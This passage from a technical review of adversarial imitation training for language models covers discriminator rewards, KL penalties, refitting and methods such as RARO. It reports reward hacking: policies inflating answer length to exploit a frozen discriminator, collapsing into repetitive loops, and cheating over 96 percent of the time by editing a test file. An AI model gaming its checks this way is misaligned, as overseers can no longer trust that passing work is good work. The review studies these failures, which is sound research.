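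Liu, Huang and colleagues' own detector needs no new training. It scores a text as the log of its probability under an instruction-tuned model minus the log of its probability under that model's base version. With a small Llama 3.2 model and its base version, the AUC on the same tests was between 0.97 and 0.98, even though most of the text came from other model families. With Gemma 2 models, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.88.

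This detector has the same form as the exact reward that Sun and van der Schaar used for best-of-N, except that it uses the instruction-tuned model in place of the SFT model. The two experiments used different models and texts, but together they show that this kind of log ratio can detect source well in one comparison and rank one policy's samples usefully in another. Good source detection alone therefore doesn't prove that a reward will rank samples badly.

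Liu, Huang and colleagues' results also show how hard it is to change a text's source without changing its quality. When a language model polished the human texts, the AUC fell to 0.85 because the polished versions scored higher, closer to the machine-written ones. They attribute the higher scores to better fluency and coherence. But the polishing model would also have added its own wording habits, so the higher scores could reflect either change.

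## What a policy does to a frozen discriminator

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which can then produce responses unlike those the discriminator was trained on. The simplest case is a frozen discriminator, whose training samples all came from the starting policy q.

### The best policy for a fixed ratio

Suppose the frozen discriminator is perfect, so that its logit is exactly ln(p/q). The developer uses the logit as the reward, with a KL penalty of weight beta towards q. Putting this reward into the formula that Cai and colleagues derived gives the best policy,

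π\*(y) = q(y) (p(y)/q(y))^(1/β) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

At β = 1, q cancels and the best policy is the demonstrator. The other cases are easier to see in logarithms:

ln π\*(y) = ln q(y) + (1/β) (ln p(y) − ln q(y)) − ln Z.

The policy starts at q and moves 1/β of the way towards the demonstrator, p. It stops short of p when β is above 1 and overshoots when β is below 1. *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls these cases interpolation and extrapolation.

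*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives another interpretation of the general formula, in which the reference model is a prior belief about which responses are good and the reward is evidence that updates it. When the reward is the log density ratio and beta is 1, the evidence is an ordinary likelihood ratio. Setting beta to 0.25 counts the same evidence four times.

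### Correctness and the stock phrase under training

In the earlier "Great question!" example, the demonstrator was correct 80 percent of the time and used the phrase in 5 percent of its answers, while the policy starts at 60 percent for both. Correctness and the phrase are independent, so training changes them separately, raising the log odds of a correct answer by 0.98/β and lowering the log odds of the phrase by 3.35/β. The last column of the table again swaps the two accuracies.

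| Beta | Answers with the phrase | Correct answers | Correct answers, accuracies swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 4 | 39% | 66% | 76% |
| 2 | 22% | 71% | 71% |
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 91% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 0.0002% | 99% | 7% |

With a strong penalty, most of the visible change is in style. At β = 4, the phrase appears 21 percentage points less often, while accuracy rises by only 6 points. At β = 0.25, the phrase almost disappears and the policy is far more accurate than its demonstrator, so overshooting can be very useful when the demonstrator is the better of the two.

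With the accuracies swapped, every step of training makes the policy worse, and with a weak penalty its accuracy falls to 7 percent. The phrase disappears just as quickly as before. A developer who judged progress by how much the answers sounded like the demonstrator's would see the same improvement in both cases.

If the developer uses ln D as the reward instead of the logit, β = 0.25 brings accuracy to 85 percent rather than 99, because ln D can't rise above zero and barely differs between responses that already look like demonstrations. The phrase still falls to 0.04 percent of answers.

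Even when the density ratio is exact, overshooting can also turn a demonstrator's rare habit into the policy's standard answer. Demonstrators recommended vinegar for the wine stain in 3 percent of their answers, and the policy did so in 0.1 percent. If the two sources otherwise give the same advice in the same proportions, the trained policy recommends vinegar 3 percent of the time at β = 1, 49 percent at β = 0.5 and 99.9 percent at β = 0.25.

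### Small habits and long answers

Habits too slight for a reader to notice grow in the same way. In the earlier word-choice example, the demonstrator chose the shorter of two words 55 percent of the time, and the policy chose it 45 percent of the time before training. At β = 0.25, the trained policy chooses it 80 percent of the time, often enough that a reader might well notice.

These small habits also put pressure on length. Suppose the demonstrator and the starting policy write answers of exactly the same lengths, and length has nothing to do with word choice. The formula for π\* multiplies the weight of an answer by (p/q)^(1/β) for every token. Averaged over the starting policy's choices at β = 0.25, this factor is

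0.45 × (0.55/0.45)⁴ + 0.55 × (0.45/0.55)⁴ = 1.25.

Each extra token therefore multiplies a length's weight, relative to its original probability, by 1.25, and 100 extra tokens multiply it by about five billion. The best policy would write until it reached the token limit. At β = 1 the factor is 1, so there is no pressure toward longer answers. At β = 0.8 it is 1.006, and 100 extra tokens don't quite double the weight. Longer answers give the policy more places to show the demonstrator's habits, so overshooting can lengthen answers even when demonstrations are no longer than samples.

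Yang and colleagues tested overshooting with an exact ratio, which they could compute without a discriminator because their demonstrator was a model whose token probabilities they could read. They made two teachers by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning, one on mathematics and one on programming, using automatic checks of correctness. Then they trained the original model against the log ratio of each teacher's token probabilities to the original's.

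At β = 1 the policy closely matched its teacher in accuracy and response length, and at larger values of β it fell between the original model and the teacher. At β = 0.8 it outperformed both teachers. It averaged 48.0 percent on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with the teacher's 46.0, and 62.1 percent on three programming benchmarks, compared with 61.2. Another 100 steps of its own training raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9 percent, so the policy's advantage probably didn't come from stopping the teacher too early.

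At β = 0.67, training could become unstable and accuracy could fall, while responses kept getting longer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the policy was favouring tokens with excessively large log ratios, and that the reward may be biased towards length. The word-choice calculation shows one way such a bias could arise.

The gains at β = 0.8 come from an unusually favourable case. Each teacher was the policy after training for correctness, so the two shared most of their habits and the ratio mainly reflected what the training had changed. When Yang and colleagues used these teachers to train a smaller model, they got better results by dividing the teacher's probabilities by those of the teacher before reinforcement learning, instead of the small model's. Habits the teacher already had largely cancel in that ratio.

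Even a ratio computed directly from a teacher's probabilities can reward bad text. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied two teacher-student pairs, ranking each student's initial responses by the teacher's log-ratio signal. The signal favoured correct, shorter responses in one pair but overlong, repetitive ones in the other. The student in the second pair learned to write such responses. At β = 1 the ideal policy would be the teacher itself, so the overshooting that the formula describes can't fully explain this collapse. A teacher may assign high probability to continuing a loop that it would almost never start, and a student that often starts such loops would then be rewarded for continuing them.

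### Weak penalties and best-of-N

Without a penalty, the formula's exponent is infinite and the policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest ratio. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and note that it happens even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because the objective does not reward variety. In the stock-phrase example, the highest-scoring response omits the phrase and gives a correct answer, or a wrong answer if the accuracies are swapped.

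Developers often use penalties close to zero. Wiliński and colleagues set beta to 0.01, and another discriminator experiment, described below, set it to 0.001. With an exact log ratio as the reward, the exponents would be 100 and 1,000. Actual runs stop long before reaching such a policy, and many training methods rescale the reward, which changes the effective penalty. The formula therefore shows only the direction in which these runs move.

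KL penalties gave little protection in Damani and colleagues' arithmetic task, where the policy could cheat by editing the test file. They rewarded one group of policies only for passing the test, with no discriminator, and tried β values of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. All of these policies cheated more than 96 percent of the time. This isn't surprising, because even at β = 0.01, a reward of 1 for passing multiplies the odds of a cheating answer over a failing one by e^100. Damani and colleagues add that a cheating answer can reuse many of the reference model's tokens and local patterns, which keeps its KL penalty low.

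Best-of-N applies the same pressure with a built-in limit. A response can win only if it is among the N samples, so selection can multiply its probability by at most N. The vinegar recommendation would therefore appear at most 1.6 percent of the time under best-of-16, compared with 99.9 percent after training at β = 0.25. The limit has little effect on common features. With two samples, the phrase's frequency falls from 60 to 36 percent and accuracy rises from 60 to 72 percent. With sixteen, the phrase appears in only 0.03 percent of selected answers and accuracy reaches 99 percent, as it does after training at β = 0.25.

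### Errors in a fitted ratio

The overshooting in these examples happens even with a perfect discriminator. A real discriminator also makes mistakes, which a policy can exploit. If the discriminator's logit is too high by e(y) for some response y, the formula multiplies that response's probability by an extra factor of exp(e(y)/β).

Suppose that answers like the one that repeats "cold water" two hundred times make up one in a million from each source. The exact log ratio is then zero, but a discriminator that has never seen such an answer might give it a logit of 10. If the discriminator scores everything else correctly and the two sources otherwise match, the trained policy writes this kind of answer 2 percent of the time at β = 1 and 99.8 percent at β = 0.5. Best-of-16 would return one at most 16 times in a million.

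The two problems need different remedies. When a policy overshoots an exact ratio, setting β to 1 will stop it at the demonstrator, but more training data for the discriminator won't help. When the policy exploits an error in the discriminator, setting β to 1 isn't guaranteed to stop it at the demonstrator, but better data or a better discriminator could remove the error. Both problems can occur in the same run, and both can make answers longer.

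### Length and a frozen discriminator

Wiliński and colleagues observed a clear case of exploitation. They started with their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had undergone SFT on GPT-5.1's demonstrations, and kept the adult and child discriminators frozen during reinforcement learning. These discriminators used eight properties: length, a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, and five numbers describing the topic.

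Because the discriminators were logistic models, Wiliński and colleagues could read off the weights. They measured length as the number of tokens divided by 2,048. In the adult discriminator, length had a weight of +2.57 and its square had a weight of +2.75. In the child discriminator, the weights were +3.75 and +0.88. These two terms alone add about 2.4 to the adult logit and 2.0 to the child logit when a response grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The discriminators also had weights on the products of length with other properties. For a response that scores 8 out of 10 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the products with those two scores change these increases by less than 0.4.

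The reward in this experiment was ln D. If a response starts at D = 0.5, adding 2.4 to its logit raises the reward by about 0.6. With beta at 0.01, that gain outweighs the penalty for any KL divergence below 60 nats, so the penalty did little to discourage longer answers.

The policy did this, and its mean response length rose from 574 tokens in the first 50 training steps to 1,480 in the last 50, while the demonstrations averaged 532. A judge model preferred the resulting policy to the original Qwen model in 58.1 percent of decided comparisons, compared with 79.0 percent for the fine-tuned checkpoint from which training began. Reinforcement learning against the frozen discriminators therefore undid much of the improvement from fine-tuning.

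When Wiliński and colleagues repeated the run but refitted the discriminators on recent samples, mean length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the policy had the 85.8 percent win rate reported earlier. It also beat the policy trained against frozen discriminators in 84.2 percent of direct comparisons.

The positive weights on length are surprising because the fine-tuned policy's responses already averaged slightly longer than the demonstrations. The discriminators also had very little difference to learn from, since the held-out AUC in the matching run was 0.52 before reinforcement learning began, barely better than guessing. A model fitted to such weak differences can have unreliable weights, and a score that keeps rising with length extrapolates far beyond the lengths where the model had much data. Estimation error is therefore the more likely explanation, though the experiment doesn't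 rule out some overshooting of a real difference.

### Why an AUC below 0.5 is a warning

As the policy trained against the frozen discriminators, their AUC fell to 0.076. AUC should fall as the policy improves, because its samples become harder to tell from demonstrations, but successful imitation would lower it only to 0.5. At 0.076, the discriminators scored a random sample above a random demonstration about 92 percent of the time.

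Reversing the scores would therefore have separated the sources with an AUC of 0.924. The policy had become much easier to distinguish from the demonstrator than at the start, and its outputs now generally scored higher than the demonstrations.

An exact ratio can also produce an AUC below 0.5. In the stock-phrase example, the frozen AUC starts at 0.82, reaches 0.5 at β = 1 and falls to 0.39 at β = 0.25, where the policy is correct 99 percent of the time. With the accuracies swapped, the AUC falls to 0.22 and the policy's accuracy falls to 7 percent. Developers can therefore infer from an AUC below 0.5 that the policy has gone beyond imitation, but not whether it has improved.

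In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) track a similar sign. They pair each demonstration with a fresh sample from the policy and count how often the discriminator's accuracy at picking the demonstration drops below chance.

### What happens without the length feature

Wiliński and colleagues also removed length from the discriminators and kept the other seven properties. The table gives win rates against the original Qwen model. They judged the policies with and without the length feature in separate batches, so the frozen and refitted discriminators are best compared within each row.

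| Properties used | Starting policy | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, with length | Fine-tuned | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Eight, with length | Original | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Seven, without length | Fine-tuned | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Seven, without length | Original | 83.2% | 84.6% |

When length was excluded from the properties the discriminators used, freezing them worsened the result by only about one percentage point. The remaining properties included the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, which are harder to raise without writing a better answer. Freezing did the most damage when the discriminators rewarded something the policy could easily change without improving its answers, such as length.

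Even with length included, the policy that started from the original Qwen model didn't produce the same runaway responses. Its frozen AUC stayed above 0.5 for both audiences, and a direct comparison between the policies from the frozen and refitted runs was inconclusive. So an unreliable weight on length doesn't always lead to exploitation. The confidence intervals in these experiments cover only the judge's comparisons, not the variation between training runs, so it is hard to say how often a repeat would give the same result.

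In a separate test, Wiliński and colleagues trained discriminators on length and topic, without the other properties. The scores correlated with length at 0.94 on held-out text for adults and 0.92 on held-out text for children. Best-of-N with either discriminator would do little more than pick the longest answer.

### A discriminator that reads the whole text

The eight-property discriminators are unusually simple, but a language model used as a discriminator can fail in the same way. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong, Chi and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen and Llama models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. The discriminator was a copy of the policy with an added output that scores each response. It trained on pairs of responses, one from GPT-5-Chat and one from the policy, so its ideal score is the log density ratio plus a constant, which has no upper limit.

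To test a frozen discriminator, Ye and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on GPT-5-Chat's responses for one pass through the data. They held the policy fixed and trained the discriminator on its output for two passes. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the policy against it. After about 300 steps the policy began to exploit the reward, writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled GPT-5-Chat's. When they refitted the discriminator instead of freezing it, they saw no such exploitation over thousands of steps.

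This comparison is less detailed than the one by Wiliński and colleagues. Ye and colleagues do not report judged quality for the policy trained against the frozen discriminator, and the two versions also differed in how the discriminator was first trained. Both papers used demonstrations from OpenAI models, so neither tests how a policy would exploit a frozen discriminator trained on human writing.

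Still, as in the experiment with eight properties, the policy and the demonstrator wrote answers of similar length before reinforcement learning. GPT-5-Chat's responses averaged 329 tokens on the main test set, and the models that Ye and colleagues had only fine-tuned averaged between 318 and 329. Developers who compared average lengths at that stage would have had no warning in either experiment.

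## Refitting the discriminator as the policy changes

A frozen discriminator goes on rewarding a cue after the policy has started to overuse it, because its training data contain no examples of the overuse. Developers can supply those examples by retraining the discriminator on the policy's current responses. Training then becomes a loop of four steps:

1. The policy generates several fresh responses to each prompt in a batch.
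2. The developer updates the discriminator on these responses, labelled 0, and on demonstrations, labelled 1.
3. The updated discriminator scores the fresh responses.
4. A reinforcement learning update makes responses that score above the average for their prompt more probable, and the others less probable. The next round starts from the new policy.

Self-play methods such as SPIN do something similar without a separate discriminator. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes self-play as the same adversarial game, in which one step fits a reward that favours the demonstrations and the other trains the policy to score higher on that reward.

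### Why an exploited cue loses its reward

Suppose 2 percent of the demonstrations and 2 percent of the starting policy's answers run past 1,000 tokens. Length is then no evidence of origin, but a discriminator that has trained on few long answers might add 2 to their logit by mistake. A policy trained against it starts to write long answers, say half the time. A frozen discriminator still adds 2. If the developer refits it on fresh samples, long answers make up 2 percent of the demonstrations and 50 percent of the samples, so their density ratio is 1/25 and the correct logit is about −3.2. The discriminator can learn this value easily because the policy, by exploiting the mistake, has produced plenty of long answers to train on. This fits the earlier result of Wiliński and colleagues, whose refitted discriminators prevented the runaway length that the frozen ones had rewarded.

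A perfect discriminator would not need refitting. If the reward is the exact log density ratio and beta is 1, a single round of reinforcement learning makes the policy match the demonstrator. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* accordingly trains its image discriminator only once. Refitting corrects estimation errors, but it also changes the policy that training ends with.

### Where the loop settles

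Against a frozen discriminator with an exact logit, the best policy moves 1/β of the way from the starting policy q to the demonstrator p. With refitting, the reward depends on the current policy π and equals ln p(y) − ln π(y). Training settles when reward minus penalty is the same for every response:

ln p(y) − ln π(y) − β (ln π(y) − ln q(y)) = constant.

Rearranging gives

ln π(y) = ln q(y) + (ln p(y) − ln q(y)) / (1 + β) + constant.

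The policy now moves 1/(1 + β) of the way to the demonstrator, so it settles short for any positive β. The table applies both formulas to the stock-phrase example at β = 0.25. The policy moves four times the distance to the demonstrator when the discriminator is frozen, but only four fifths of that distance when it is refitted.

| | Starting policy | Frozen | Refitted | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
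| Answers with the phrase | 60% | 0.0002% | 9% | 5% |
| Correct answers | 60% | 99% | 77% | 80% |
| Correct answers, accuracies swapped | 80% | 7% | 65% | 60% |

Refitting keeps a policy that starts out more accurate than the demonstrator from collapsing to 7 percent accuracy, though its accuracy still falls. If the demonstrator is more accurate, refitting also stops the policy from overshooting it and reaching 99 percent. Cai et al. and Ye et al. both set beta to 0.001, at which the policy settles at almost exactly the demonstrator's accuracy.

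If the policy matches the demonstrator, the discriminator gives every response the same score and the policy can learn nothing more from it. The final discriminator is then useless for best-of-N sampling, so a developer who wanted a lasting reward as well as a better policy doesn't get one. *GLARE* warns against treating its discriminator's score as a policy-independent measure of quality.

Training can also become noisy as the policy gets close to matching its target. Ye and colleagues subtract the group's average score from each response's score, then divide by the group's standard deviation. When the true scores are nearly equal, most of the variation is estimation error, and the division scales that error up to the size of a normal training signal.

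In practice, a policy's responses can remain easy to tell from the demonstrator's. Ma and colleagues reran Ye and colleagues' method with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and GPT-5-Chat's responses as demonstrations. Over 748 updates, the discriminator picked GPT-5-Chat's response over a fresh Qwen sample 89 percent of the time on average. Wiliński and colleagues' discriminators, which used eight measured properties of the text, could barely tell the sources apart after fine-tuning. A policy can match its demonstrator on those properties and still be easy to recognise from the full text.

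### Cycling and forgetting

The loop can also fail to settle, even with exact discriminators. Suppose the developer measures the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one, sets beta to 0.5, and trains the policy to its optimum before each refit. Each round then moves the policy to the demonstrator and an equal distance past it. In the stock-phrase example, the phrase goes from appearing in 60 percent of answers to 0.2 percent and back, while accuracy goes from 60 percent to 91 percent and back. If beta is above 0.5, the policy approaches the demonstrator over successive rounds, but if it is below 0.5, the swings grow. Small policy updates between refits avoid the problem.

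Forgetting causes a different kind of cycle. Ma and colleagues give the example of a policy that can answer correctly, invent an answer or refuse. If it switches from inventing answers to refusing, the fresh samples contain few invented answers, and the discriminator gets little further training against them. If the policy later returns to inventing answers, they may score well again.

Researchers had already faced this problem with image generators. Early adversarial text generators used the same loop with recurrent networks and small pretrained models. TextGAIL also trained its policy directly on human texts. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* points out that training a modern reasoning model directly on expert texts would require demonstrations of the expert's reasoning as well as the answers.

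The usual remedy is to store old samples and mix them into the discriminator's training data, as Damani and colleagues do. Ma and colleagues fill half of each batch from a store covering roughly the last 16 steps. In their example, there are two possible answers, A and B. The teacher gives A 80 percent of the time and the current policy gives it 20 percent, so A scores 2.77 nats above B. If recent policies gave A half the time, mixing in their samples reduces the difference to 2.01. A still earns the higher reward, but the reward depends less on any single version of the policy.

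Storing samples from earlier policies raised average judged scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points across two policies and three judge models. In the one run reported in detail, it reduced the number of times the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance from six to one. But if no samples are ever discarded, the exact ratio would favour responses that the early policies seldom gave, even when the current policy matches the demonstrator perfectly, and so push the policy past the demonstrator.

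The discriminator and the policy also have to improve at compatible speeds. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that the reward saturates if the discriminator is too strong and carries little information if the discriminator is too weak. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* stops updating the discriminator while its recent accuracy is above a threshold. *GLARE* pairs a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 3-billion-parameter discriminator, partly to keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead.

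### A critic that compares two answers

Cai and colleagues designed RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) to address these difficulties. One language model serves as both the policy and the critic, which compares the policy's answer with an expert's.

In the mathematical tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie, and 0 for choosing the policy's answer. Its best strategy is to choose an answer only when that choice is more than 55 percent likely to be right. The policy receives 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. If the policy's answers were indistinguishable from the expert's, a critic without the tie option would have to guess, and the policy would receive 0 or 1 at random. With ties, the policy receives a constant 0.6, which gives no learning signal but adds no noise. Half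 of the critic's training comparisons come from a store of all past answers.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. For Countdown, the number puzzle described earlier, they used GPT-5's solutions as demonstrations and discarded the puzzles GPT-5 couldn't solve. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems with known answers. For poetry, the demonstrations are human poems from the Poetry Foundation, and GPT-5 wrote the prompts and judged the results. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and the win rate against the human poem for the third.

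| Task | Parameters | Before training | SFT | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath | 3 billion | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath | 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 1.5 billion | 0.0% | 2.3% | 7.8% | none available |
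| Poetry | 3 billion | 0.0% | 2.3% | 17.2% | none available |
| Poetry | 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none available |

RARO's accuracy on Countdown also improved with more reasoning, from 33.1 percent with 256 tokens to 61.3 percent with 4,096, while the SFT model stayed at 40.7 percent. The trained policy tried different combinations and rejected those that missed 24. It can't have copied this search from the demonstrations, which contained only final answers. RARO needed more training steps than reinforcement learning with a verifier, and each step took 15 to 32 percent longer.

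Cai and colleagues removed one component at a time on DeepMath with the smallest model. Removing either the critic's written reasoning or the expert's answer lowered accuracy by about five points. Accuracy fell from 41.3 percent to 35.4 without the store of old answers, 38.6 without ties and 39.4 with separate models for policy and critic. Sampling of the test questions alone gives each figure a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the last two differences could be due to chance.

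The training curves show how the weaker versions failed. Without written reasoning, the critic labeled every comparison a tie and the policy stopped learning. Without the expert's answer, the policy's reward varied much more. Without the store, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps as the policy cycled through patterns that the critic temporarily misjudged. Eventually this critic also labeled every comparison a tie. Even the full method oscillated on poetry, although its validation score rose overall.

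### Does the critic find errors?

When every demonstration is correct, a critic that can check an answer can often tell who wrote it. In Countdown, the critic receives only expressions such as (45 − 23) + (20 / 10), and if one doesn't equal 24, the policy must have written it. A DeepMath answer may be just π or y = x. Answers this short show few of the writer's habits, so the density ratio depends largely on correctness. The gap between RARO and training with a verifier is also smaller on Countdown, where checking takes a little arithmetic, than on DeepMath, where it can mean solving the problem again.

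The strongest evidence that the critic can identify correct answers comes from comparisons without demonstrations. Cai and colleagues had the policy generate 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, and the critic chose between them in pairs in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 41.6 to 53.6 percent for the smallest model and from 57.8 to 68.4 percent for the largest. A critic trained only to detect an expert's style would have had little basis for choosing between two of the policy's own answers.

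The critic may not have learned this from labels of origin. It is prompted to pick the correct answer from the two, not the one the expert wrote. It therefore starts out judging correctness, and training on origin may mainly improve an ability it already has. The ablations include neither a neutral prompt nor an untrained critic, either of which would help separate what the critic learned in training from what it could already do.

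The critic also misses many errors. After about 150 steps, it picked a winner in only about 30 percent of comparisons and called the rest ties. The smallest DeepMath model ended training with an accuracy of 41 percent. If the training answers were about that accurate, about 59 percent were wrong, and the critic could have caught at most about half of them.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* provides cleaner evidence. Its judge is a separate model that reads one answer and outputs a single token, "reference" or "generated", without writing out its reasoning or seeing an expert answer. On four-digit multiplication and deriving chemical formulas, policies trained only on this judge's score matched policies trained with a verifier. Damani and colleagues' discriminator, used alone, had barely raised accuracy on the arithmetic task with an editable test file. On that task, a policy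 trained with a 32-billion-parameter judge overtook the verifier-trained policies after 4,000 steps, although it trained for longer than they did. The result still shows that a strong enough judge can work without RARO's reasoning and comparisons.

The paper attributes these gains to a curriculum. Once the policy has matched the superficial features of the reference answers, the judge has to use deeper features to tell the two apart. Stronger judges and longer training both helped, as we would expect if this explanation is right. But all three tasks have short answers in a fixed format, so the policy had few superficial features to match before the judge needed deeper ones.

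Ye and colleagues found no such benefit from a larger discriminator in open-ended chat. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, increasing the discriminator from 3 to 7 billion parameters lowered the judged score from 48.9 to 47.8. They attribute this to an imbalance between the two models. A larger discriminator may also detect more stylistic differences in long answers, whereas short answers contain little for it to detect except mistakes.

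### Longer texts and cues that persist

The curriculum works only if the policy can remove the superficial differences. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes a case in image generation where it can't. Photographs and generated images differ in fine texture, and a discriminator that can separate them by texture is less likely to learn to detect more useful faults. Using real photographs as the demonstrations produced visible artifacts, while using a stronger generator's images gave clean results.

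Human demonstrations of open-ended text may contain similar cues. *GLARE* trains a policy to continue meetings from a partial transcript and a question about what the group will discuss or decide. Its data come from 2,207 real meetings, and the demonstrations are what people said next. In a human audit of 100 transcripts, 62 gave enough context for a meaningful forecast, 22 gave partly enough, and 16 gave too little. In those 16, the real continuation probably depends on facts the policy can't know. A discriminator could use such details to recognise the human text, and the policy might earn a higher score by inventing its own. The evaluation didn't measure factual accuracy, so it can't show whether this happened.

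The *GLARE* policy improved on its SFT starting point. Three people judged 50 pairs of continuations for each comparison. They preferred *GLARE* to SFT in 62 percent of judgements of utility, meaning progress on the meeting's question, and in 69 percent of judgements of human-likeness. They preferred *GLARE* to the real continuation in 28 percent of judgements of utility and 17 percent of judgements of human-likeness. The evaluators also had a short description of the direction the real meeting took, so both scores partly reflect agreement with the demonstration, and the utility score is weaker evidence of quality than its name suggests.

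Ye and colleagues trained five chat models on GPT-5-Chat's responses. GPT-4o scored each response against its own reference answer, and a score of 50 means parity. The table gives results on their main test set, where GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 and averaged 329 tokens per response.

| Policy | Score, SFT | Score, refitted discriminator | Tokens before training | Tokens, SFT | Tokens, refitted discriminator |
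|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 320 | 395 |

Every policy scored higher with adversarial training than with SFT alone, and human raters preferred the adversarially trained policies more than half the time in nearly all comparisons. The SFT model reused more of GPT-5-Chat's exact phrases but scored lower, so the gain didn't come from copying phrases. Without a warm-up for the discriminator, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy scored 49.0, no better than with SFT.

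The 14-billion-parameter policy's small lead over GPT-5-Chat may reflect longer answers and the choice of checkpoint more than greater ability. All five policies wrote answers 13 to 33 percent longer than GPT-5-Chat's, although a refitted discriminator can easily learn to penalise length. The answers on this test set were also longer than before training, although Ye and colleagues suggest that their method preserves the original model's lengths. Refitting apparently prevented runaway growth in length, but not a smaller increase. Ye and colleagues also chose checkpoints by GPT-4o's score among those with acceptable lengths.

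When Ma and colleagues reran the method, its average advantage over SFT ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the policy and the judge. Chen and colleagues question whether chat models need the loop. They sampled responses from each starting model once, paired them with GPT-5-Chat's, and trained the model with a brief round of SFT followed by DPO. This matched or beat Ye and colleagues' method in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set, and training was ten times faster. DPO avoids the problem of a frozen discriminator because it never rewards newly generated responses. But DPO did much worse in Cai and colleagues' mathematics experiments, where the best of three rounds left the 7-billion-parameter model at 36.9 percent, below its accuracy before training. Fresh samples may therefore matter more when the policy has to discover how to reason than when it mainly has to adopt a stronger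 model's way of answering.

### The demonstrator as a ceiling

An exact refitted ratio rewards a demonstrator's mistakes until the policy makes them just as often, as with the test-file cheating described earlier. In Sun and van der Schaar's SPIN experiment, the policy initially scored slightly above the demonstrations and ended slightly below its own starting score, which is consistent with this effect.

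This ceiling hardly affected the Countdown policy, because all its demonstrations were correct and it still solved only 54.4 percent of the puzzles. The ceiling matters more when experts make mistakes or nobody can say which answers are right. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* also trained a policy to write abstracts for US medical research grants from their titles. Scientists found the policy's abstracts harder to tell from real ones than those of leading commercial models. The policy succeeded at what the discriminator rewarded, but this doesn't show that the proposed research is any good.

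The discriminator and policy can also converge on behavior worse than the demonstrator's. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other without outside information can converge on shared shortcuts. RARO's failed runs are an extreme case, since a critic that always calls a tie receives a reward of 0.55 and the policy receives 0.6, whatever the policy answers. Refitting can't correct this if the discriminator has stopped distinguishing the answers. Developers then need information from outside the loop, such as the automatic check that Damani and colleagues combine with their discriminator's score.

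## Limiting what the discriminator sees and decides

A developer can bring outside information into training by choosing which properties of a response the discriminator receives. The developer can also use an automatic check to determine whether the response is correct, so that the discriminator only judges how it is written.

### A density ratio over chosen features

A feature map turns a response y into a shorter description z, such as its length and topic. If the discriminator receives only z, its ideal logit is ln p(z) − ln q(z), where p(z) is the total probability that the demonstrator gives to all responses with description z, and q(z) is the same total for the policy. Responses with the same description therefore get the same score.

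In the stock-phrase example, the demonstrator is correct 80 percent of the time and the policy 60 percent, and the policy writes "Great question!" far more often. If the feature map keeps only correctness, a correct answer scores +0.29 and a wrong one −0.69, with or without the phrase. The correct sample then scores higher than the wrong one in every such pair, up from 76 percent of pairs with the full ratio.

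The feature map also limits what the policy can learn. With this frozen logit as the reward and beta at 1, the best policy is

π\*(y) = q(y) p(z)/q(z).

The policy produces each description as often as the demonstrator does, but the relative frequencies of responses that share a description don't change. In the example, the policy becomes correct 80 percent of the time and still uses the phrase in 60 percent of its answers. The frequency of a discarded property can change only if that property is correlated with a retained one. If the policy's correct answers contained the phrase more often than its wrong ones, rewarding correctness would make the phrase more common.

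A feature map can't make up for a weak demonstrator. If the policy starts at 80 percent accuracy and the demonstrator is at 60 percent, the same training lowers the policy's accuracy to 60 percent.

### Eight features for two audiences

Wiliński and colleagues call their method Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED). Its discriminators, which rewarded length in the frozen run described earlier, use eight features of each response. Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, supplies two by rating the response's helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, supplies the response's shares of five topics. The last feature is length in tokens.

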